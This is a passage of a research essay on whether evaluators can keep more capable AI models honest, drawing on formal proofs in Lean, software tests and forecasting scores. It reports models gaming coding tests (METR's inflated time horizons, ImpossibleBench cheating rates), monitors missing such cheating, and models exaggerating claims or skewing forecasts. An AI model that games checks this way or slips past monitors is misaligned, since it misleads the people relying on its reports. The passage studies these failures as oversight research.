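Wei predicted a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI furthest ahead on verifiable tasks. If he is right, training will produce the largest gaps between models and people where checks are best, so those gaps would damage honesty the least. The size of the gap alone would then not justify the erosion forecast's prediction that the detection rate will fall.

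The evidence for Wei's prediction is mixed. Chess supports it, because a program can learn from who won each game, and programs now play far better than any person. The language models of 2023 are a counterexample. Leike told Filan in an interview that they were vastly better than people at translation and at knowing facts, but significantly worse at arithmetic. Yet arithmetic is among the easiest tasks to check, and translation is much harder to grade by rule. The models had learnt to translate and recall facts largely from pre-training on human text, which does not require checking answers. Wei's prediction may therefore apply only to abilities that models gain from rewards.

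Measurement is also biased towards confirming the prediction. Researchers can show that a model outperforms people only where they can grade its answers. A lead in business strategy, for instance, could go unnoticed for years. The known leads would therefore cluster in checkable domains even if models' leads overall did not.

### Gaps within a single model

Researchers have also tested whether language models check answers better than they produce them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three forms of this generation-verification gap. The factual gap is like the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. The computational gap arises in problems like the round trip, where finding a solution takes more work than checking one. The aesthetic gap appears when someone can recognise great writing but can't produce it.

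To compare checking facts with producing them, researchers invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models on sentences stating them. The models consistently learnt to judge whether a stated fact was correct before they could supply it themselves. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern when tested on real events. They could neither check nor produce facts about sparsely documented events, could only check facts about better-documented ones, and could do both for the best-documented ones.

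The researchers then replaced some answers and trained the models again. The models gave the new answers, but when asked to check answers, they still confirmed the old ones as well as the new. Such a model would be poor at evaluating claims about anything that had changed, even though it could give the current answer itself.

Chandak and colleagues found that models were about as accurate at checking as at answering on two benchmarks of exam questions and maths problems. Smaller models were worse at checking. The contrast with Davidson and colleagues' result probably comes partly from the scoring. Davidson and colleagues averaged a model's accuracy on true and false statements, so guessing would score 50%. Chandak and colleagues showed the model each option separately and gave credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. With ten options, a checker that judged each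 one correctly 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of questions if its errors were independent.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a much wider gap of the computational kind. They trained a model of about a billion parameters to tell Hamiltonian cycles from invalid routes through the same network. It scored each route by how much more probable training had made it, according to the formula

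r = β ln(π / π₀),

where π is the probability that the trained model would write that route, π₀ is the same probability before training, and β is a positive constant. On networks it had not seen before, the model gave the valid route the higher score 99.3% of the time. Yet it never produced a valid route itself. The formula explains how this can happen. If training makes a correct route a thousand times more probable, the route gets a high score, but if its probability started at one in a trillion, the model will still almost never write it.

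Answers can also be easier to produce than to check. Chandak and colleagues compared producing an answer to throwing a dart. A larger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge can still be hard to locate. If A of the S possible answers are correct, random guessing takes S/A attempts on average to find one, so a task with many correct answers can be easy. For example, anyone can produce two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links. But if two large networks have the same number of links, it may be hard to tell whether they are the same network drawn in two ways. Checking can still be easy when there are many correct answers. Half of all whole numbers are odd, for instance, and the last digit shows whether a number is one of them. Checking becomes hard when the line between right and wrong answers is complicated, and a model that gains from false claims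 can search for false claims close to that line.

### True answers and convincing ones

All these comparisons measure the difficulty of producing a true answer against that of checking it, and the objection relies on the same comparison. But honesty depends on how easily a model can produce a convincing false answer, and on whether the evaluator can tell it from a true one.

The detection rate therefore depends on which false answers the evaluator sees. Davidson and colleagues remarked that an evaluator can reject "Banana" as the French capital far more easily than "London". Razin and colleagues tested their model on a fixed set of invalid routes, not on routes that another model had learnt to make convincing. An evaluator that performs well on ordinary mistakes may do worse after training has removed the obvious ones and left those it misses. Existing evaluators already tend to err by accepting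 wrong answers. When Chandak and colleagues had strong language models grade answers without a key, more than 80% of the graders' errors were of this kind.

The two comparisons can give different results even for the round trip, where checking a route is far easier than finding one. If a model claims to have found a route, it has to list the towns, and the evaluator can follow them on the map. But a model that has failed to find a route can claim that none exists, which takes no work. NP guarantees a short certificate only for "yes" answers, and nobody knows of one that would always prove a "no". If the claim is false, the evaluator may be able to disprove it only by finding a route, which is the task it gave the model. If the evaluator accepts the claim and scores it above an honest "I couldn't find one", training will reward the false claim. Developers can make such claims riskier by drawing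 some of the maps around a route they chose in advance, so they know one exists. This works only if the model can't tell those maps from the others.

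## Do proofs and software tests remain good checks on much stronger models?

Mathematical proofs and software tests are the strongest cases for the objection, because a computer can check both without an evaluator as capable as the model that did the work. But a proof checker shows only that a formal statement follows from the axioms, and a test suite shows only that a program gives the expected outputs on certain inputs. People usually want to know something slightly different, such as whether a model has solved a famous problem or whether its software works.

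### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and leave small gaps for the reader to fill. A referee has to understand the argument to judge it, so this check depends on the evaluator's ability. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

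A proof assistant removes this dependence. Lean, the one behind the results discussed below, is a programming language in which an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even:

- The definition says that a whole number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k.
- The statement says that for all m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even.
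- The proof takes a and b such that m = 2a and n = 2b. Then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), so k = a + b meets the definition.

In Lean, every step has to follow from a basic rule or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks that each step applies its rule correctly. If the author had written k = a + b + 1, the kernel would have rejected the proof at that step. The kernel doesn't have to find steps or judge whether an approach is promising. The author can use any method to find the proof, including an AI model that nobody trusts, because the kernel checks every proof the same way. Longer proofs take more computing time to check, but checking them doesn't require more insight.

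The detection rate for the claim "this formal statement has a proof" is therefore close to 1 and barely depends on the capability gap. It is slightly below 1 because the kernel is software and could contain a bug, which a more capable prover would be more likely to find. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by also checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry" or assume extra axioms, but a computer can list every use of either.

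The kernel can also reject honest claims, because a correct proof fails if its author hasn't spelled out every step. Spelling them all out used to be so laborious that few mathematicians tried. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, wrote that the work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. AI has made it easier. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, it published a Lean proof alongside the written one. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents took about 88 hours to find a solution, and GPT-6 Astra, another of its models, took a further 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

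### What the Navier–Stokes proof establishes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The official problem lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Under A and B, the motion always stays smooth, while under C and D it can break down.

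OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The official problem allows this, but someone who reads that "the equations can break down" may assume this happens without an outside force, which is a stronger claim. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have proved this stronger version. "The equations can break down" describes both theorems, and Lean can't show which one a reader has in mind.

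Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that OpenAI's proof is correct. This is reasonable for the theorem, but the certification doesn't establish that the proof in the written paper is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean code proves the theorem by a partly different route from the written proof.

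They began with a simple claim, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a false argument for it, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since p(0) is 1 but the product at x = 0 is −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). This proves the theorem, but the argument they asked ChatGPT to translate is still wrong.

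They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. At one point the proof has to limit the size of a function, written N⁻¹F, that depends on another function F. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, ignoring signs. The paper claims that

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C·‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

while the closest result in the Lean code amounts to

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K·‖F‖ₘ₊₅,

where C and K don't depend on F. Taking in one more order of derivatives can only make the right-hand side larger, so the Lean result is weaker. It is enough for the Lean proof, but it doesn't confirm the paper's claim. In another place, both the bound and the method of proving it differ.

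Bastounis and colleagues explain why this is likely. An AI system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and nothing in that process compares the code with the written argument. If the written argument contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof. They claim that the Lean code gives no assurance that OpenAI's written proof is right, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

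They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a task they show to be harder than the halting problem. This is a worst-case result, like the halting problem's, so it doesn't show how often a careful reader would miss a bad translation. Their own work gives some reason for optimism, because ChatGPT identified each discrepancy in just over three minutes once they told it which passages they suspected. But they describe confirming its findings as delicate and very time-consuming.

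### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes claim (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. In contrast, each of the ten results OpenAI published on 1 August came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI has therefore increased its output faster than its formal checking, although it says it will add more formalisations.

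Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

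Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but the actual error rate is unknown because nobody had checked all the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he was most concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half. These take even specialists a long time to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

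The way OpenAI arrived at these results makes weak checks riskier. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but false proof for each of the other 3,700. If reviewers accept every true proof and only 5% of the false ones, 185 of the 485 proofs they accept, or 38%, will be wrong. The kernel would reject practically all the false proofs, however many the model wrote.

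The number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether a formalised result is true, but it matters for judging how capable the model is, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Lean also cannot establish that a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions. The list's maintainer, Thomas Bloom, had marked the problems "open" because he personally knew of no solution. The researchers, rather than the model, made the false claim, but checking the proofs would not have exposed it.

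### Is the formal statement the real problem?

Even when a Lean proof is complete, someone has to confirm that the statement it proves is the problem people care about. A dispute over another Millennium Prize Problem shows how hard this can be. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and part of the problem is to show that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that a model had proved this part.

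A committee of five outside physicists assessed the proof and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, and didn't need to because they had a Lean proof. Five people could therefore assess a result that might otherwise have taken years to referee.

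But whether the formal statement answers the official problem is disputed. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, argues that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the official description explicitly excludes. Roughly, weak existence means showing that a series of approximations has some limit without showing that the limit has the properties the theory needs. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, nevertheless called the proof a "very important milestone".

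The same critic objected to OpenAI's description of related work as a "completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of fundamental particles. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the theory OpenAI constructed contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires. When the committee assessed the Yang–Mills work, it mainly checked that the Lean code matched the written claims. That check would not show whether the claims justify the announcement.

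These objections all concern what the theorem means, not whether the Lean proof contains a faulty step, and settling them takes expertise in mathematical physics. Because the kernel checks the proof, people don't have to check a million lines of reasoning themselves, but they still have to understand the definitions.

Some statements are much easier to check than this one. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a particular function all lie on one line, and once Lean has a definition of the function, the statement takes only a few lines. On 20 November, Alpöge posted a Lean proof of it, produced with Anthropic's model Claude, and admitted that he had not yet mastered Claude's share of the reasoning. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof, but another Hindustan Times report says that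 nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming the statement. Both could be true if the specialists checked only that the code runs. Either way, checking the statement should take little work, because it is short however long the proof is.

### Passing the tests and doing what was asked

Software tests are less thorough than formal proofs. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the evaluator runs the tests itself, it will catch a model that falsely says they pass. But passing them doesn't show that the program works on other inputs. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year would pass any set of tests drawn from the years 1901 to 2099, but it would be wrong about 2100.

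Tests can also reject programs that work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 tasks from real open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests based on the original human fix. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of these tasks that its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details of the original fix that weren't in the description, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, and said that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

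If training used such tests, a model that remembered the original fix or guessed what the tests checked for would score better than one that followed the description. Because OpenAI selected tasks that models often failed, its audit was likely to find tests that reject good code and doesn't show how often the tests accept bad code. Replacement benchmarks need such audits too. In July 2026 OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro, which is a harder benchmark of the same kind.

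METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has looked at the opposite error, in which tests accept code that isn't ready to use. In a 2025 comparison, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it could be merged (added to the project) as it stood. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of three projects to review code that AI agents had written for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also rejected some of the original human fixes.

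Maintainers reject code for poor style or for not fitting the rest of the project, as well as for bugs, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would, so this doesn't mean that half the passing code was broken. But it does show that tests can miss much of what maintainers require. Although a model that reports only that the tests pass is making a true claim, an evaluator can't use the tests alone to verify a claim that the work is ready to merge.

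### How often models exploit the tests

The results so far could come from models trying to do the task and falling short. A model can also pass a test in a way that defeats its purpose, which can greatly change how capable it appears. METR measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

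The high figure is about 24 times the low one, but the model need not have cheated on most tasks to produce that gap. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures, so a few long tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Still, someone who relied only on the automatic scores could have credited the model with far more ability than it had demonstrated without cheating.

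To measure cheating directly, researchers need tasks that an honest model can't pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the task description. A model that follows the description will fail, so every pass counts as cheating. In one version based on SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more often.

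These rates come from a setup designed to elicit cheating, so they don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, where the description and the tests usually agree. GPT-5 is also more than a year old. The results still show that a model can learn to treat passing the tests as the goal, even when this conflicts with what the user asked for.

In another version of the benchmark, the models cheated less when they could stop and report that the task was impossible. GPT-5's cheating rate, for example, fell from 54% to 9%. This loosely fits the condition for honesty derived earlier, in which giving more credit for admitting failure makes a false claim less attractive. The fit is only loose because the researchers changed the instructions, not the rewards used in training.

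They also used other language models to detect the cheating. These monitors caught 86–89% of it on short programming puzzles, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, where the models were changing large, unfamiliar projects. When the test no longer separates honest work from cheating, the evaluator has to read the code, so the detection rate again depends on the evaluator's ability.

### The specification

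Proofs and tests both depend on a specification, a precise statement of what a proof should establish or what a program should do. Even in simple cases, a specification can miss something obvious. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of names, but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a model could prove in Lean that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same names as the input. With both conditions, a proof would rule out every wrong program, including those that no set of tests would catch.

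Nobody can write a complete specification for most software. A web browser has to display millions of pages in ways that their readers find sensible, and "sensible" has no formal definition. Developers can prove that parts of the browser meet exact requirements, such as keeping one site from reading another's data, but they still have to judge the rest by testing it and reading the code.

An imperfect specification limits how much even a perfect check can support honesty. Suppose a model claims in English to have solved a problem and supplies a Lean proof of a statement it wrote itself. Lean's kernel always catches an invalid proof, but a reader has to notice if the statement is weaker than the English claim. If readers notice only 30% of the time, the detection rate is below the 40% needed in the earlier example, so training would reward the exaggeration even though every proof was valid.

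This gives developers a reason to settle the specification before the model starts work, and to have someone other than the model write it. If a mathematician writes the formal statement of a conjecture and the model only has to prove it, the model can't weaken the statement. This is easiest for problems that people can already state exactly. It is harder when the model chooses the question, and an evaluator then has to judge both the formal statement and whether the question was worth asking. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected a model had chosen the questions in some of the October manuscripts, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer a question about this.

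The erosion forecast is therefore wrong about claims with an exact specification that people have written or can fully understand. A model could be far more capable than any mathematician and still be unable to get a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis past a sound kernel. It could still be dishonest by exploiting a gap between the specification and what people wanted. Finding that gap takes judgement, and evaluators can fall behind as models improve. But reading a theorem and its definitions is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, so evaluators can focus their limited effort there.

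## Do predictions keep a forecaster honest once they resolve?

Evaluators can check a forecast only once it resolves, meaning that the event has happened or the deadline has passed, whereas a computer can check a formal proof as soon as it is written. Checking a resolved forecast is usually trivial, since anyone can see whether it rained on Tuesday, including people who could never have predicted it. But forecasters mostly give probabilities, and a dry Tuesday doesn't show that a forecaster who said "70% chance of rain" misreported their belief. Evaluators therefore need a scoring method that rewards forecasters for reporting what they really believe.

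### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

The usual measure is the Brier score. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, define it for n questions as

(1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − Yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability forecast for event i, and Yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

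Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. Its expected loss on that question is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's report affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p = q, so the forecaster expects its best score when it reports what it believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. A forecaster that believes an event is 70% likely expects a loss of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it reports 90%, the same as if it reported 50%.

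The evaluator needs only the outcome to calculate the score. It doesn't have to follow the forecaster's reasoning or decide whether the forecaster exaggerated, because exaggeration raises the expected loss whether or not anyone detects it. The evaluator can therefore be less capable than the forecaster. For example, a person who knows nothing about the weather can score a system that predicts it better than any meteorologist.

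Forecasters have little incentive to avoid small exaggerations, since overstating a belief by 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the expected loss. The incentive also depends on rewards that rise in step with the score. If a contest pays only the winner, for example, an extreme forecast that happens to come true can beat more cautious ones, so exaggerating may be worth the risk.

### AI forecasters in 2026

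The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction. The benchmark uses only questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit, according to the paper that introduced it, *ForecastBench* (2024). That paper found that the best models of the time did worse than superforecasters. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

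FRI acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but its objection to the old baseline is fair.

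Good Judgment also points out that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that no ForecastBench entrant had reliably beaten the market price by August 2026. A proper scoring rule doesn't discourage copying. If the market price is the best estimate available, a forecaster that repeats it may be reporting its real belief. But a good score earned by copying doesn't show that the system could forecast an event that has no market.

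Results from live tournaments are similar. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. Metaculus also directly compares its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

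Scoring these systems didn't require anyone to forecast better than they did, and it would still work if they became much better than any person. However, all the questions had short horizons. ForecastBench publishes preliminary rankings about 10 days after a system's first submission and full rankings after 50 days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that the questions resolved so far were skewed towards the shortest horizons. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months. A forecaster at Mantic, an AI forecasting company, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

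### Ten-year questions

A scoring rule makes honesty the best policy on average, but evaluators need many resolved questions before the average shows through the luck. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a forecaster's yes-or-no predictions are right 80% of the time or only 70%. It assumes 70% unless the record is so good that a 70% forecaster would match it less than 5% of the time, and it wants an 80% chance of recognising a forecaster who really is right 80% of the time. By the usual approximation, the number of independent questions it needs is

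n = [(1.645·√(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842·√(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 119,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. The forecaster would have to get about 92 of the 119 right. If the evaluator instead starts by assuming 80% and looks for evidence of 70%, it needs about 109.

One-month questions supply that many answers quickly. ForecastBench's preliminary rankings, for instance, require at least 225 resolved questions, which typically take about 10 days to accumulate. But an evaluator who asks 119 ten-year questions in 2026 has to wait until 2036 for the answers.

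Even then, the questions may not be independent, because a war, a recession or a new technology can decide many of them at once. If ρ is the correlation between being right on one question and being right on another, n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 119 questions are worth about 9, and no number of further questions would bring the total above 10.

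Forecasts about AI may already show this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September. These misses might mean the forecasters' methods don't work for AI. But AI abilities tend to rise together, so dozens of misses might all come from a single mistake about the speed of progress.

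Some long-range questions may have no clear answer even when the date arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a commercial AI forecaster whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. After about five minutes, the forecaster gave a probability of 7%. According to its explanation, the United States has no routine, population-wide count of colds, so even a real fall of this size might be hard to demonstrate.

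Developers will also have replaced today's models long before 2036. A score that arrives then can't change how they trained a model in 2026. They could use the late scores to train a newer model, but its pre-training data may already include the outcomes. A company that outlasts its models does have a reputation to protect, and buyers could compare its old forecasts with what happened, but those forecasts would come from models it no longer sells.

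### Testing forecasters on past events

Researchers can avoid the wait by backtesting, which means asking a model to forecast events that have already happened, using only information from before a chosen date. A ten-year forecast with a 2015 cutoff could be scored today. Hindustan Times describes companies that give an AI snapshots of old data and rerun it on the same questions as often as they like.

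*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models trained on text from the web can recall outcomes while appearing to predict them. Telling a model to ignore what happened after a chosen date doesn't work, because it can't reliably identify when it learnt something. If developers rewarded such answers in training, they would teach the model to present recalled outcomes as forecasts and make up reasoning to support them.

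Restricting the model's searches to old web pages doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-limited search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A model could infer from such a result that something unusual was going to happen.

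The questions themselves can also reveal the outcome. If a company shut down in 2024, few news articles cover its performance in 2025, so researchers who write questions from news articles are unlikely to ask about it, even though people in 2024 could reasonably have done so. A question about a company in a backtest is therefore a hint that the company survived. Choosing questions that resolved early causes a similar bias. By 2026, a question about whether something will happen before 2030 can only have resolved as "yes", because evaluators can't confirm a "no" until the deadline. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* therefore recommends using only questions for which evaluators could already have confirmed any possible answer.

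Several papers have used backtests to claim that language models outperform superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against relying on these claims because many of the papers report problems with leaked information, and it recommends live tournaments instead. Training a model only on text from before the events would keep it from learning the outcomes, but researchers would still have to choose the backtest questions without hindsight.

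### Forecasts that affect what happens

Some forecasts never resolve because people act on them. Suppose a company uses a model to estimate the probability that a new product would succeed, and launches the product only if the estimate is at least 50%. If the estimate is 40%, the company never finds out whether the product would have sold. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) mentions a similar case from criminal justice. If a judge jails a suspect because of a prediction that the suspect will reoffend, nobody can verify the prediction.

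A forecaster can lose its incentive to be honest when its forecast affects whether the question resolves. Suppose a model's best estimate is that a product has a 60% chance of success. If it reports 60%, the company launches the product and the model's expected Brier loss is 0.24. If it reports 40%, the company doesn't launch and the question never resolves. A developer who counts unresolved questions as zero loss would reward the model for false pessimism.

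The company could restore the incentive by launching 1 in 20 of the rejected products at random and multiplying the model's losses on those by 20. The expected loss for reporting 40% would then be 0.28, the same as if the company launched every product, and the model would again do better by reporting honestly. This might be affordable for small product trials, but few people would accept it for decisions about prisoners or wars.

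Even when the condition is met, the outcome may not show the condition's effect, which is what people care about. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer could be "yes" merely because an existing slump helped them win. Nobody can rerun an election, so FRI is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe the difference. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

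A forecast can also influence its own outcome. If a trusted model announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the sensible aim is then a "fixed point", a forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it, but they note that a question can have several. Suppose the bank would have a 10% chance of failing if the model announced 10%, and a 95% chance if it announced 95%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the expected Brier loss is 0.09 for the first and about 0.05 for the second, so the forecast that makes failure more likely gets the better expected score. An evaluator who only compared forecasts with outcomes would find the model accurate and miss its influence on the bank. Keeping the forecast secret until the question resolves would prevent that influence, but would also prevent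 anyone from using the forecast.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Evaluators can test some forecasts before the outcomes are known by asking related questions and looking for contradictions. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup contradicts itself if it gives the team less than a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since a team must do that to win. An evaluator can tell that at least one of the forecasts is wrong without knowing how good Argentina is, but can't tell which.

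Fluri and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly with questions about 2025 and later. They measured each contradiction on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | What has to hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
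| Monotonicity | Some quantities can move only one way, such as a world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating the board makes no difference to who is winning, as any amateur can confirm. Yet the program's estimate of the winning chances sometimes changed by a lot. So a weak evaluator can expose mistakes by a much stronger system. But the mistakes were rare. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the program's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% of positions. Letting the program search eight times as many moves reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and the threshold. As systems improve, evaluators may therefore have to look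 for contradictions deliberately.

Contradictions can also indicate how accurate a forecaster is. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treated a model's probabilities as prices and measured the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For example, if a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The researchers' actual measure uses a more elaborate market based on the same principle.

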